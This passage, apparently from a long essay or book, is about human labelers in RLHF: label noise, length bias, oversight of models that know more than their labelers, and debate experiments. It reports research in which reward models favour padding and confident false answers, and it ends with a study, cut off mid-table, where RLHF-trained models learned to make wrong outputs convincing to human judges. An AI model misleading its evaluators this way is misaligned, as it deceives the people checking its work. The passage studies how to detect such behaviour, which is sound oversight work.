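The results don't show that screening made the ratings correct. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the screened workers' ratings and those of experts was 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The margin of error ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or even negative. The CloudResearch workers did no better. The screened workers clearly shared a way of rating, but it may have differed from the experts'.

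The tests also let through at least one person who was not trying. This worker made no more than one mistake in the first round and finished the hour of rating, but often submitted scores in less time than it takes to read the article. This was visible only in the record of their clicks. Excluding this person's scores raised the group's agreement in that round from 0.396 to 0.454.

Entrance tests of this kind are probably weaker now. On the same 50 questions, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.83 with the experts'. A candidate who pasted the questions into a chatbot might therefore pass more easily than one who answered them honestly. A conversation about why the candidate chose one summary over another, as in OpenAI's video calls, would be harder to fake but would take much more of a researcher's time.

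### Work that researchers had not expected to do

A year after leaving most of this work to Scale AI, OpenAI's researchers were doing much more of it themselves. They built their own website, where each labeler had a profile and could receive a different set of questions. The website supported several kinds of task, let labelers explain a decision or object to a question, and stored everything in a central database.

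Much of the remaining work was ordinary supervision, such as answering questions in the chat room, reviewing disagreements and deciding whom to keep. The researchers also had to keep labeling, because they could measure a labeler's agreement with them only by doing the same comparisons. For InstructGPT, they used the same labeling interface as their contractors. They also graded candidates' written answers and revised instructions that proved confusing.

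Stiennon and colleagues reported that their training data took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a significant amount of their own. They could not afford to have labelers spend a similar amount of time writing excellent summaries, so they could not find out whether a model learns more from comparisons than from examples.

Some of this work was already becoming a specialty. The 2020 paper's acknowledgments list Beth Barnes for help with hiring labelers, separately from the people who helped with computing and software. Keeping experienced labelers reduced the work, because every replacement needed training. At least six people thanked for labeling in 2020 appear again in the InstructGPT acknowledgments two years later.

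Regular contact also gave researchers information they couldn't get from agreement rates. Anthropic invited its select crowdworkers to a Slack channel and emailed them, partly so they could report problems. The workers pointed out that some newer models took longer to reply, which meant people paid by the task earned less, and Anthropic raised their pay.

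## How labeling errors affect the trained model

Screening and supervising labelers is worth the expense only if better labels lead to a better model. A reward model can learn the right standard from labels that are often wrong if the mistakes are random, but it learns the wrong one if labelers share a bad habit. When researchers count very rare failures, even a few random mistakes can outnumber the real cases.

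### Random mistakes and shared habits

Suppose careful labelers would choose summary A over summary B with probability p, but random slips reverse a share e of all labels. A recorded vote for A is either a real vote for A or a vote for B that a slip reversed:

observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p = 0.6 and e = 0.2, the observed preference for A is 0.56. A is still ahead, and the preferred summary stays ahead at any error rate below one half. Subtracting one half from each side shows how much its lead shrinks:

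observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Halving a lead roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it. If mistakes reverse a fraction e of the labels, closely matched pairs therefore need about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as they would without mistakes. In the example, A's lead is twice its standard error after 96 labels without mistakes, but after 274 if mistakes reverse 20% of the labels.

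| Share of labels reversed at random | Labels needed for a close pair, compared with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

A reward model fits one pattern to thousands of pairs, so random mistakes on different pairs cancel out much as they would across hundreds of labels for a single pair. In practice, nobody buys that many labels for one pair.

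Random labeling errors also shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores. If careful labelers would prefer A to B 95% of the time, the reward model should score A 2.9 points higher. If 20% of the labels are reversed, A is preferred in only 77% of them, and the gap falls to 1.2 points. A still scores higher, but the penalty for straying from the original model is now larger relative to the reward, so the policy will learn less unless the researchers lower the penalty.

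Collecting more labels does not correct a habit that labelers share. Suppose labelers want good summaries but also like long ones, and choose as if each summary's score were its quality plus b times its length. A reward model trained on their choices will learn that sum, and more labels will only make its estimate of b more precise.

Training the policy then amplifies labelers' biases, such as a preference for length. Suppose quality and length vary independently among a model's summaries, and labelers give length half as much weight as quality. Keeping the higher-scoring of two summaries raises length by 0.25 standard deviations on average, while keeping the highest-scoring of 64 raises it by 1.05. Quality also rises, from 0.5 to 2.1 standard deviations above average, which makes the added length easy to overlook. Reinforcement learning can increase length further because it changes what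 the model writes. If length is much easier to increase than quality, much of the later gain in score may come from length.

Bai and colleagues divided Anthropic's comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first preference model and scored its output with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model gave higher scores than the second because the policy had started to exploit errors peculiar to the first. This method would not detect a habit common to the crowdworkers, because the habit would appear in both halves of the data and both preference models would reward it.

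### Experiments with deliberately damaged labels

Researchers can test the formula by deliberately reversing labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's public data, which contains 160,800 training comparisons. The formula predicts that the score gap between close pairs halves when 25% of labels are reversed. In the experiment, the average gap halved at 16% for a small reward model and at 33% for one with 23 times as many parameters.

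Little of this was visible in accuracy on held-out comparisons. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and it still scored above 61% with 30% reversed. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that a preference model's accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Reversing 10% of the labels is like dividing the number of comparisons by about 1.6, which is a small change on a logarithmic scale. Yet it also changed the small model's choice on 11% of the test pairs.

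Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The more labels he had reversed, the less the picking helped. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, although the reward model's own scores for them kept rising as the number of responses grew. Wu scored the picks with the reward model trained on the undamaged labels, so the result does not directly show what people would have preferred.

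The effect of labeling errors depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed the small model's choice on 40% of test pairs, nearly as much as making every label random. Reversing the labels on the clearest 30% changed its choice on 23%. This is a problem for human labeling because people are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. However, the experiment reversed every label in the chosen group, which teaches the model the opposite preference on those pairs, while a tired labeler would get only some of them wrong.

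Random labeling errors strengthened the model's preference for longer responses. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were randomly reversed. Random reversals favor neither long nor short responses, so the most likely explanation is that noise obscures a simple pattern like length less than it obscures subtler ones.

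Other studies have found broadly consistent results. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 0.843 to 0.757. With entirely random labels, it fell to 0.532, about what guessing would give. Accuracy on safety questions stayed at 0.743 or higher in every condition except the fully random one, probably because those questions have clearer answers.

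*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reversed some preference labels, making reversals more likely for some pairs than others depending on features such as length. Accuracy dropped sharply as reversals increased, especially for DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. A version of DPO that also learned which pairs were likely to be reversed did better at every error rate tested. The researchers could check what this version had learned because they had set the pattern of reversals themselves, but the true pattern is unknown with real labelers.

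### How many real labels are wrong

Estimates of the error rate in real data vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of Anthropic's comparisons are mislabeled. If those errors were random, determining which of two similarly good responses is better would take about 20 times as many labels as it would without errors.

The labeling errors are probably not all random. If 39% of the held-out labels were randomly reversed, even a perfect reward model could match only 61% of them. Wu's small model matched more than 61% even after he had reversed another 30% of its training labels. Either the 39% estimate is too high, or many of the supposed errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

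To correct labeling errors, *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human label on every comparison where a trained reward model disagreed with it. These comparisons made up 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of OpenAI's Reddit summary data. Policies trained on the edited data improved more than policies trained on the original, and the paper concludes that the reversals fixed more labels than they spoiled. This suggests that a reward model can identify many of its own labelers' mistakes. It doesn't show that a fifth of OpenAI's labels were wrong, because the policy could have improved overall even if some reversals did harm.

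### Why discarding weak labels did not help in 2020

Leaving out low-confidence labels or the weakest labelers did not improve OpenAI's 2020 reward model and generally made it less accurate.

The formula shows how discarding the less accurate people's labels can make a dataset less useful. Suppose half the labels come from people who are wrong 10% of the time and half from people who are wrong 30% of the time. Together they are wrong 20% of the time, and each label is worth 0.36 of a perfect one. Keeping only the better half raises the value of each label to 0.64 but leaves half as many, so the value per label bought falls to 0.32. Discarding the weaker half would help only if those people were wrong more than about a third of the time.

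OpenAI's weaker labelers were probably better than that. On the hardest comparisons, the least proficient ones agreed with researchers about 65% of the time, as often as researchers agreed with each other. If everyone's mistakes were independent, these labelers were wrong on about 23% of those comparisons. The result is not a reason to keep people who guess, because their labels add only noise.

Low-confidence labels can also help a reward model learn to tell two decent summaries apart. People tend to be unsure about close pairs, so a model trained only on obvious choices has few such examples from which to learn. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this with OpenAI's 2020 data. Labelers split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip, while in another comparison all 22 preferred the clearer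 account of a relationship with a separated man.

The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement between labelers, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels and one chosen at random. They tested the resulting reward models on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the range of agreement levels was the most accurate and improved fastest, while the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. When labelers split evenly on a pair, the majority's choice is close to random, and careful labeling can't make that pair much more useful for training.

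Gooding and Mansoor also compared each reward model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings put the summaries in the same order, and 0 means there is no relationship between the two orders.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
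| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on the spread produced the best coherence and relevance but much worse factual consistency than training on the high-agreement set. A team that mainly wants to stop a model from inventing facts might therefore do better with comparisons that labelers find easy. Each set had only 2,000 comparisons, so these differences may not hold for larger datasets, but they are a reason not to treat high agreement as the goal when choosing what to label.

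### Reward models compared with their own labelers

If training averages out labelers' random mistakes, a reward model could match the researchers' standard more closely than the labelers do. Anthropic's largest preference model did so by a small margin. In OpenAI's 2020 project, the reward model did only as well as a single labeler. The table shows how often the reward model and a single labeler each agreed with a researcher on pairs of summaries from the same small model trained by imitation.

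| Compared with a researcher | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another researcher | 73 ± 4% |
| One labeler | 78 ± 2% |
| Majority of three or more labelers | 84 ± 3% |
| Smaller reward model (1.3 billion parameters) | 72 ± 5% |
| Larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 78 ± 4% |

A reward model that had learned the labelers' common standard perfectly should do about as well as their majority vote. The larger reward model fell 6 points short, so it had removed some of the labelers' random mistakes but added errors of its own. Anthropic's crowdworkers had agreed with researchers less often than OpenAI's labelers did, which left more random error for training to remove. This may be why Anthropic's preference model could outperform its crowdworkers.

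### The preference for longer summaries

The best-documented preference that labelers shared in the 2020 data was for longer summaries. The team's summaries had to be between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the trained policies wrote close to the upper limit because of this preference.

Labelers who prefer longer summaries may not be making an error, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. Researchers showed a similar preference on one set of comparisons, choosing the longer summary 55.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for labelers. But if length itself increases the reward, a policy can improve its score by padding.

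To find out how much of the policy's success came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model to the labelers' choices:

log odds of preferring A = (appeal of A's source − appeal of B's source) + k log(length of A / length of B)

The last term measures the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal makes it zero and leaves an estimate of how often labelers would prefer one source to the other at the same length. With this adjustment, the trained models' advantage shrank, but they still beat the human-written summaries. Labelers also preferred the larger model's summaries when the team directly compared summaries of similar length.

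This adjustment treats useful detail and padding alike. If a policy's summaries are longer because they include more of what matters, the adjustment removes some of the real improvement. The adjusted figure is therefore a conservative estimate of the improvement in quality, if length affects labelers in the simple way the formula assumes.

The reward model seems to have favored length more than the labelers did. OpenAI asked labelers to improve existing summaries, then had other labelers compare the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. When the edit made the summary longer, labelers preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time and the larger reward model preferred it 89.2% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, labelers still preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time, but the same reward model preferred it only 66.0% of the time.

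Averaging out labelers' random mistakes would produce part of this difference, because those mistakes hide a shared bias as well as a real preference. On summaries from the larger imitating model, labelers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time, and their rate of agreement implies that each was wrong about 17% of the time. The formula predicts that without those mistakes they would have chosen the longer summary 60.5% of the time, close to the reward model's 60.3%. The match is partly luck, since the reward model and the labelers favored length equally on summaries from the smaller imitating model.

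### How much better labels improved the 2020 models

OpenAI's 2020 models wrote far better summaries than its 2019 models, which mostly copied from the source text. The team put great effort into the 2020 labels, but model size, the starting model, the collection method, the instructions and the hiring all changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much that effort helped.

The labels had improved. Chance-corrected agreement between labelers and researchers, adjusted for the number of options, at least doubled. Since a label's value depends on the square of this agreement, each label in 2020 was worth at least four from 2019, if the mistakes were random and the 2019 paper's appendix table is right. The number of labels can't explain the improvement, because both projects collected between 60,000 and 65,000 for summaries. More labels wouldn't have fixed the 2019 project either if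 its labelers shared a habit of rewarding copied sentences.

Model size also mattered. OpenAI trained its two final reward models on the same labels, and the larger one agreed with labelers 2 to 5 percentage points more often, depending on the summaries. The larger model was also less likely to favor summaries that ended with a pointless request for advice. About two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, and many of these asked for advice. The team took human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller model preferred the version with the added question 66% of the time, and the larger one only 25%, so increasing model size reduced this error without better labels.

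The training algorithm had improved too. The 2019 team used one network both to write text and to predict its reward, and the 2020 team found that separate networks clearly worked better.

OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the labels by training the 2020 model on the 2019 labels, or by collecting new labels under the old rushed conditions. It published neither experiment. Better labels were probably necessary to remove the reward for copying, since a larger model would have learned that habit at least as well. How much of the remaining improvement the better labels explain is unknown.

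### When failures are rarer than labeling mistakes

Random mistakes average out when researchers want to learn a general tendency, but not when they want to find or count rare events. Suppose 10,000 items contain one real failure, and labelers raise a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. They will flag about 100 harmless items, so even if they catch the real failure, only about one flagged item in 101 is a real failure. Labeling ten times as many items would turn up ten real failures and about 1,000 false alarms, which is the same proportion.

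A second labeler helps much more. If the two make mistakes independently, they will both flag only about one harmless item, so about half of the items flagged by both will be real failures. But false alarms are often correlated, because a passage that one careful reader misunderstands may be ambiguous to everyone.

Redwood Research faced this problem when it tested its injury classifier. The project had over 100 labelers, but 25 of them supplied more than 95% of the labels. New labelers had to match the staff's answers on ten gold items. Passing showed that they understood the task, but not that they were as accurate as Redwood needed, since someone who is wrong 5% of the time would pass 60% of the time. Staff also audited some labels.

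According to *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, labelers marked 2,447 of the 100,033 ordinary test passages as containing an injury. Redwood tested four versions of the classifier, and each missed only two or three of those 2,447. Two labelers checked each passage and disagreed on 391, so each was wrong on roughly 0.2% of passages, or about 200. With one label per passage, labeling mistakes would have outnumbered the classifier's failures by far more than ten to one.

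If two labelers made mistakes independently, both would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one passage in the whole test. The weak point was the 391 disputed passages, whose labels a more trusted auditor decided. If the auditor was wrong on 2% of them, about eight labels would be incorrect, which is more than the number of failures by any version.

The four versions missed four different passages in total. Redwood's researchers considered only one of these clearly injurious, a passage that reveals a character's death. In another, a character is told he "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean he was hurt, ill or drunk. The final version missed this passage and one that implied a death in a past life. The researchers called the past-life passage "technically injurious", but far from a direct description of injury. With a slightly narrower definition of injury, the final version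 might have had no failures.

Redwood estimated that between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50,000 of the sentences that passed its filter would still contain an injury, but the margins of error were too wide to tell the four versions apart. Writing quality was much easier to measure. Labelers compared filtered and unfiltered sentences for 5,000 prompts per version, enough to estimate their preference to within about 0.7 percentage points. Two or three wrong labels could have doubled the measured failure rate or reduced it to zero, while a few careless answers among 5,000 comparisons hardly affect the average.

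Buying more labels was expensive. Daniel Ziegler, the first author of both OpenAI's 2019 paper and Redwood's, discussed the cost in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Labeling a separate sample for each of the four versions would have taken four times as many labels, so the team reused one set and adjusted the results statistically.

Ziegler regretted the definition of injury more than the number of labels. Counting ambiguous passages as injuries made sense in training, but the same definition meant the classifier was also tested on cases where people could reasonably disagree. He would have preferred a strict definition for the test and a wider one for training, so that the difference gave a safety margin.

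In his final assessment of the project, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) said it had fallen "well short" of its aim. Some failures had nothing to do with labeling. After the paper came out, a colleague wrote a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier assigned a 0.10% probability to an injury. Ziegler did not blame the contractors, who had written borderline examples because their instructions encouraged it. For future work he suggested, among other things, counting only injuries that the text describes vividly, which would also leave labelers with much less to disagree about.

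## Can non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do?

Careful labelers with clear instructions can still approve a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot what to take for a headache, and it recommends ibuprofen. Three labelers might approve the reply for different reasons, and their labels would look the same in the data. One skimmed the question and missed the warfarin. Another read every word but didn't know that the two drugs together can cause dangerous bleeding. The third knew the risk but thought a chatbot should answer briefly and leave such warnings to a pharmacist.

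The labeler who skimmed would change their mind after reading more closely, and the one who didn't know about the drugs would do so after learning a single fact. Neither remedy would change the mind of the labeler who dislikes warnings. Ignorance is an especially difficult problem for a training project because people tend to lack the same facts, so a majority vote won't remove the mistake. Researchers call the general problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do "scalable oversight."

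It is often hard to tell whether labelers lack knowledge or effort, and the two problems call for different remedies. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers on Prolific judged 900 responses from AI assistants. When the researchers looked at cases where the workers disagreed with an AI judge, the researchers tended to side with the AI judge. They suggested that the workers might have known too little about the subject or spent too little time on it.

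### Dead links and a false account of US elections

An early sign of trouble in Anthropic's 2022 project was that crowdworkers often preferred replies that contained dead web links, which Bai and colleagues described as probably among the simplest "lies" to debunk. Workers could have caught these by clicking the links, without any special knowledge, so better instructions or hourly pay might have fixed the problem. But workers who skip a five-second check are also unlikely to spend an hour checking a reply.

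The other sign came from the reward model trained on these workers' choices. Bai and colleagues tested it on pairs of replies that Anthropic's researchers had written to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It scored the better reply higher 86% of the time, compared with a reported average of 75% for people. In all three pairs it got confidently wrong, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer containing misleading information higher than an admission of ignorance.

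In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The honest reply says it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. The other reply claims to have done the search, then says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of them, "nearly all". There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reply also gives each state one elector per member of the House of Representatives but leaves out the two for its senators. Most of the rest is accurate, and it all reads like a good encyclopedia entry.

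No crowdworker judged this pair, so the example doesn't show that people would have made the same choice. The reward model was trained only on text written by models, and Bai and colleagues thought the unfamiliar style might explain why it got this example wrong. But one would also expect this error if the labels came from people who rarely check facts, since someone who doesn't know how many electors there are would find one reply useless and the other excellent.

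### The case for experiments on human judges

Irving and Askell of OpenAI argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that alignment research should study the people who answer the labeling questions. They started from the premise behind all this labeling work, that human values are too complex to write down as rules, so an AI system has to learn them from people's judgments of particular cases. If people answered every question accurately, the only uncertainty left would be in the machine learning.

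People answer questions inaccurately for several reasons. They make snap judgments and have biases. They lack relevant knowledge, such as the medicine and law that may be needed to decide whether an injury counts as malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more thinking than anyone can do. Irving and Askell nevertheless assumed that such questions have right answers, which are the ones a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time, and help in noticing their own biases. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium.

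A skeptic could argue that people's opinions have no stable core, so removing their errors may not leave a definite answer. Irving and Askell quoted the economist Robert Sugden's warning that a human being is not a rational creature trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They accepted that real people might not have such an answer, but replied that a method based on persuading a judge through discussion does not require the judge's values to be consistent.

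They also expected the problem to grow as AI improves. A model trained on human judgments may learn to give answers that sound right but are wrong, without any intention to deceive, because its training may never separate the truth from what people say is best. Debate between two AI systems might help, since a judge can follow an argument they could never have thought of, but it might also make matters worse. Irving and Askell pictured debate as an amplifier that would strengthen a good judge's reasoning and a bad judge's biases, so it would work only if the judge's ability was above some threshold. They admitted that the threshold was only an intuition and might be so high for some questions that even strong judges would fall short.

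Experiments are needed to find out whether real people are above the threshold. No AI system in 2019 could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having two human experts debate, one of them lying, with a layperson as judge. They hoped that selecting and training judges might produce "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals.

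Their informal trials showed how much the debate format matters. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the layperson misunderstood the question, the honest expert never noticed, and the layperson picked the liar. In the next debate the layperson could ask questions throughout, and every judge who read the transcript identified the honest expert.

Two objections are harder to answer. Experts are used to telling the truth and may lie badly, which would make the judges look better than they would against an AI that lies well. And researchers can score judges only on questions with known answers, while the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving and Askell raised both objections, and worried most that experiments would make a method look effective when it isn't. They hoped comparisons would carry over to future systems even if absolute scores did not, so that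 a debate format that beats another today would probably still beat it later.

Current models argue well enough that researchers no longer need people to play the debaters. That removes the worry that human debaters will lie clumsily, but the judges are still the same kind of people, and researchers still need to measure how well they judge.

### Quoted sources, smaller pieces and critiques

One approach is to change the task so that a non-expert can do it. WebGPT's labelers checked claims against quoted sources, which takes careful reading but little knowledge of the subject. However, a model can satisfy these labelers by quoting selectively. Contractors also compared WebGPT's answers with popular Reddit answers, but they saw no citations and gave only an overall preference, so the comparison did not show that checking claims against sources made WebGPT's answers true.

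OpenAI's book project divided the task instead, so that nobody had to read a whole novel. But if a book has 100 passages and labelers miss a serious error in 1% of them, at least one error survives in about 63% of books. Other errors appear only when the book is considered as a whole. For example, every chapter summary can be accurate while the book summary misses that the narrator has been lying throughout.

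Some tasks do not divide into easy parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a new AI system is secretly scheming against its developers. Someone can split this into smaller questions, such as how relevant a particular experiment is, but experts may disagree about those too, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. The paper still considers the method useful, because each part only has to be easier to judge correctly than the original question. Decomposition therefore reduces the need for expert judgment but does not remove it.

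Labelers can also judge a whole task with the help of critiques written by a model. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had models point out flaws in summaries, and two years later OpenAI did the same for computer programs. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), such critiques have helped people find flaws but sometimes describe problems that don't exist. Checking a false alarm takes time, but checking one alleged flaw is usually faster than searching a whole program for unknown ones. If the labeler can't check the critique, however, they are only trusting the model that wrote it instead of the model that wrote the answer.

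A recent study of legal paperwork supports the idea that AI help works best when people can check it quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to decide whether requests for rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit met seven requirements. They worked faster with the assistant. Their precision (the share of their positive findings that were right) rose or held steady on all seven requirements, and their recall (the share of true cases they found) did so on six. They sometimes relied on the assistant too much, but still caught most of its mistakes. The researchers suggested looking for tasks where a person can verify an answer faster than they could produce one, which would include spotting a missing signature but not a subtle error of medical judgment.

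### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Labelers often have only a chatbot that is usually right, without citations or a critique. Bowman and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2022 by having non-experts talk with a language model they knew to be unreliable and then answer hard multiple-choice questions, some about factual knowledge and some about long passages. Participants using the model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. The researchers suggested that they did well by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

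Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed that data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right than those who exchanged one or none. A simple rule of giving your own answer if you know it, and otherwise accepting the model's, could account for much of the success. This rule works when people know things the model doesn't, but it involves no skill in judging the model's claims.

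A short calculation shows why this advantage disappears as models improve. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right with probability *a*, the person is right with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is:

a(1 − b) / [ a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b ]

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, a person is right 55% of the time, and the person overrides the model on a random 20% of questions. Their combined accuracy is 71%, so the person would do better to accept the model's answer every time. Overriding helps only on questions where the person is more likely to be right than the model. There may be a few of these on subjects the person knows well, but there are fewer as models improve. A supervisor who knows less than the model therefore needs evidence beyond their own knowledge, such as an outside source or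 a contradiction in the model's replies.

Recchia and colleagues designed two experiments around these numbers. They chose questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language, because few participants would know much about these subjects. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four questions before and after talking with a GPT-3.5 model whose direct answers were right 75% of the time. Participants received instructions on the questioning techniques that Bowman and colleagues had recommended.

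Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's answers. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they did better than the others on the questions where the model was wrong, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to catch.

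The researchers read the 72 conversations in which the participant reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply changed its answer and argued for the correct one. In 40, the participant really did supervise the model, by drawing out a contradiction, piecing together the answer from several questions, or both. But this method depends on the model contradicting itself, and a better model might defend the same false answer consistently.

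The second experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers on Upwork who had already done well on a small version of the task, and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions. The freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

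| Group | Average accuracy | Spread between people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the model's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| Saw the model's answer and its research list | 73% | 6 points |
| Saw neither (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

After twenty minutes of research, participants scored no higher than they would have by agreeing with GPT-4 every time. They were also more confident in its answers after the research than before, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust whatever supports an existing belief. For example, someone who confirms three true details in a long answer may become more confident in its false conclusion.

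Seeing the model's answer also made people's accuracy vary much less. The ten who worked without it were just as accurate on average, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to establish that the model's answers held back the best researchers.

### Debates in front of human judges

An opponent can raise doubts that these freelancers did not have, but the early results were poor. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people hard reading-comprehension questions and short arguments for competing answers, in debates of one or two turns. The arguments did not make people's answers more accurate.

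Results improved the next year. Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see, and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Judges were more accurate with debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors under consultancy arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have brought up. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models also helped human judges. With a single adviser, however, judges agreed with the adviser more often and became less accurate as the adviser got stronger.

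These comparisons made the single adviser easy to beat. The researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 50%. This is a fair model of an adviser that might be lying, but most models people use are right much more often. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which a supervision method had helped human judges do better than they would if they were simply told a modern frontier model's own best answer.

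Later studies tested whether debate could correct people who start with a false belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Both groups were more accurate after debates than after sessions with a single adviser. Debates also led fewer people to abandon a correct answer and made the skeptics less overconfident.

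The most recent large test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. It covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, and recruited judges so that about half held a false general belief about the topic. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 49%.

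The gain is less impressive than it sounds. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group, so their final accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points and could be no better than chance. Because these judges started below 50%, answering at random would also have raised their score. The evidence that debate moved people toward the truth is stronger when several judges vote. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

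Asking another AI model would also have been more accurate. GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 85% of the time before reading any debate, and Gemini 3 Flash 93% of the time, probably because the facts were in their training data. A person who wants a correct answer about mirror life would therefore do better to ask a model than to hold a debate and trust their own verdict. Human judges matter because a developer may not know whether the models are honest. Testing how well humans judge in that situation would require questions that the judge's other sources can't settle, and these questions were too easy for the models.

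Results with AI judges suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study of four supervision games. Debate succeeded more often than the other methods when the gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system was held equal, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

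### Whether training on approval teaches models to mislead

All of these experiments took the model as given. Training on labelers' judgments could make matters worse by changing the model to suit their weaknesses. If people approve a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and a share *c* of the model's answers is correct, then:

approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and labelers approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so they approve 60% overall. If the model raises its share of correct answers to 60%, overall approval rises to 64%. If it instead makes its wrong answers convincing enough that labelers approve 50% of them, overall approval rises to 65%. Training on approval rewards both changes, and it rewards persuasion more when labelers struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones.

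In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether models trained this way learn to mislead the people judging them. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people judge each model's output from before and after training. For the question-answering model, they used two reward models, one based on judgments of the same kind of task and the other on votes from a public website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing each program's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

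The judges were 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The table shows results from before and after the model's training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
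|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
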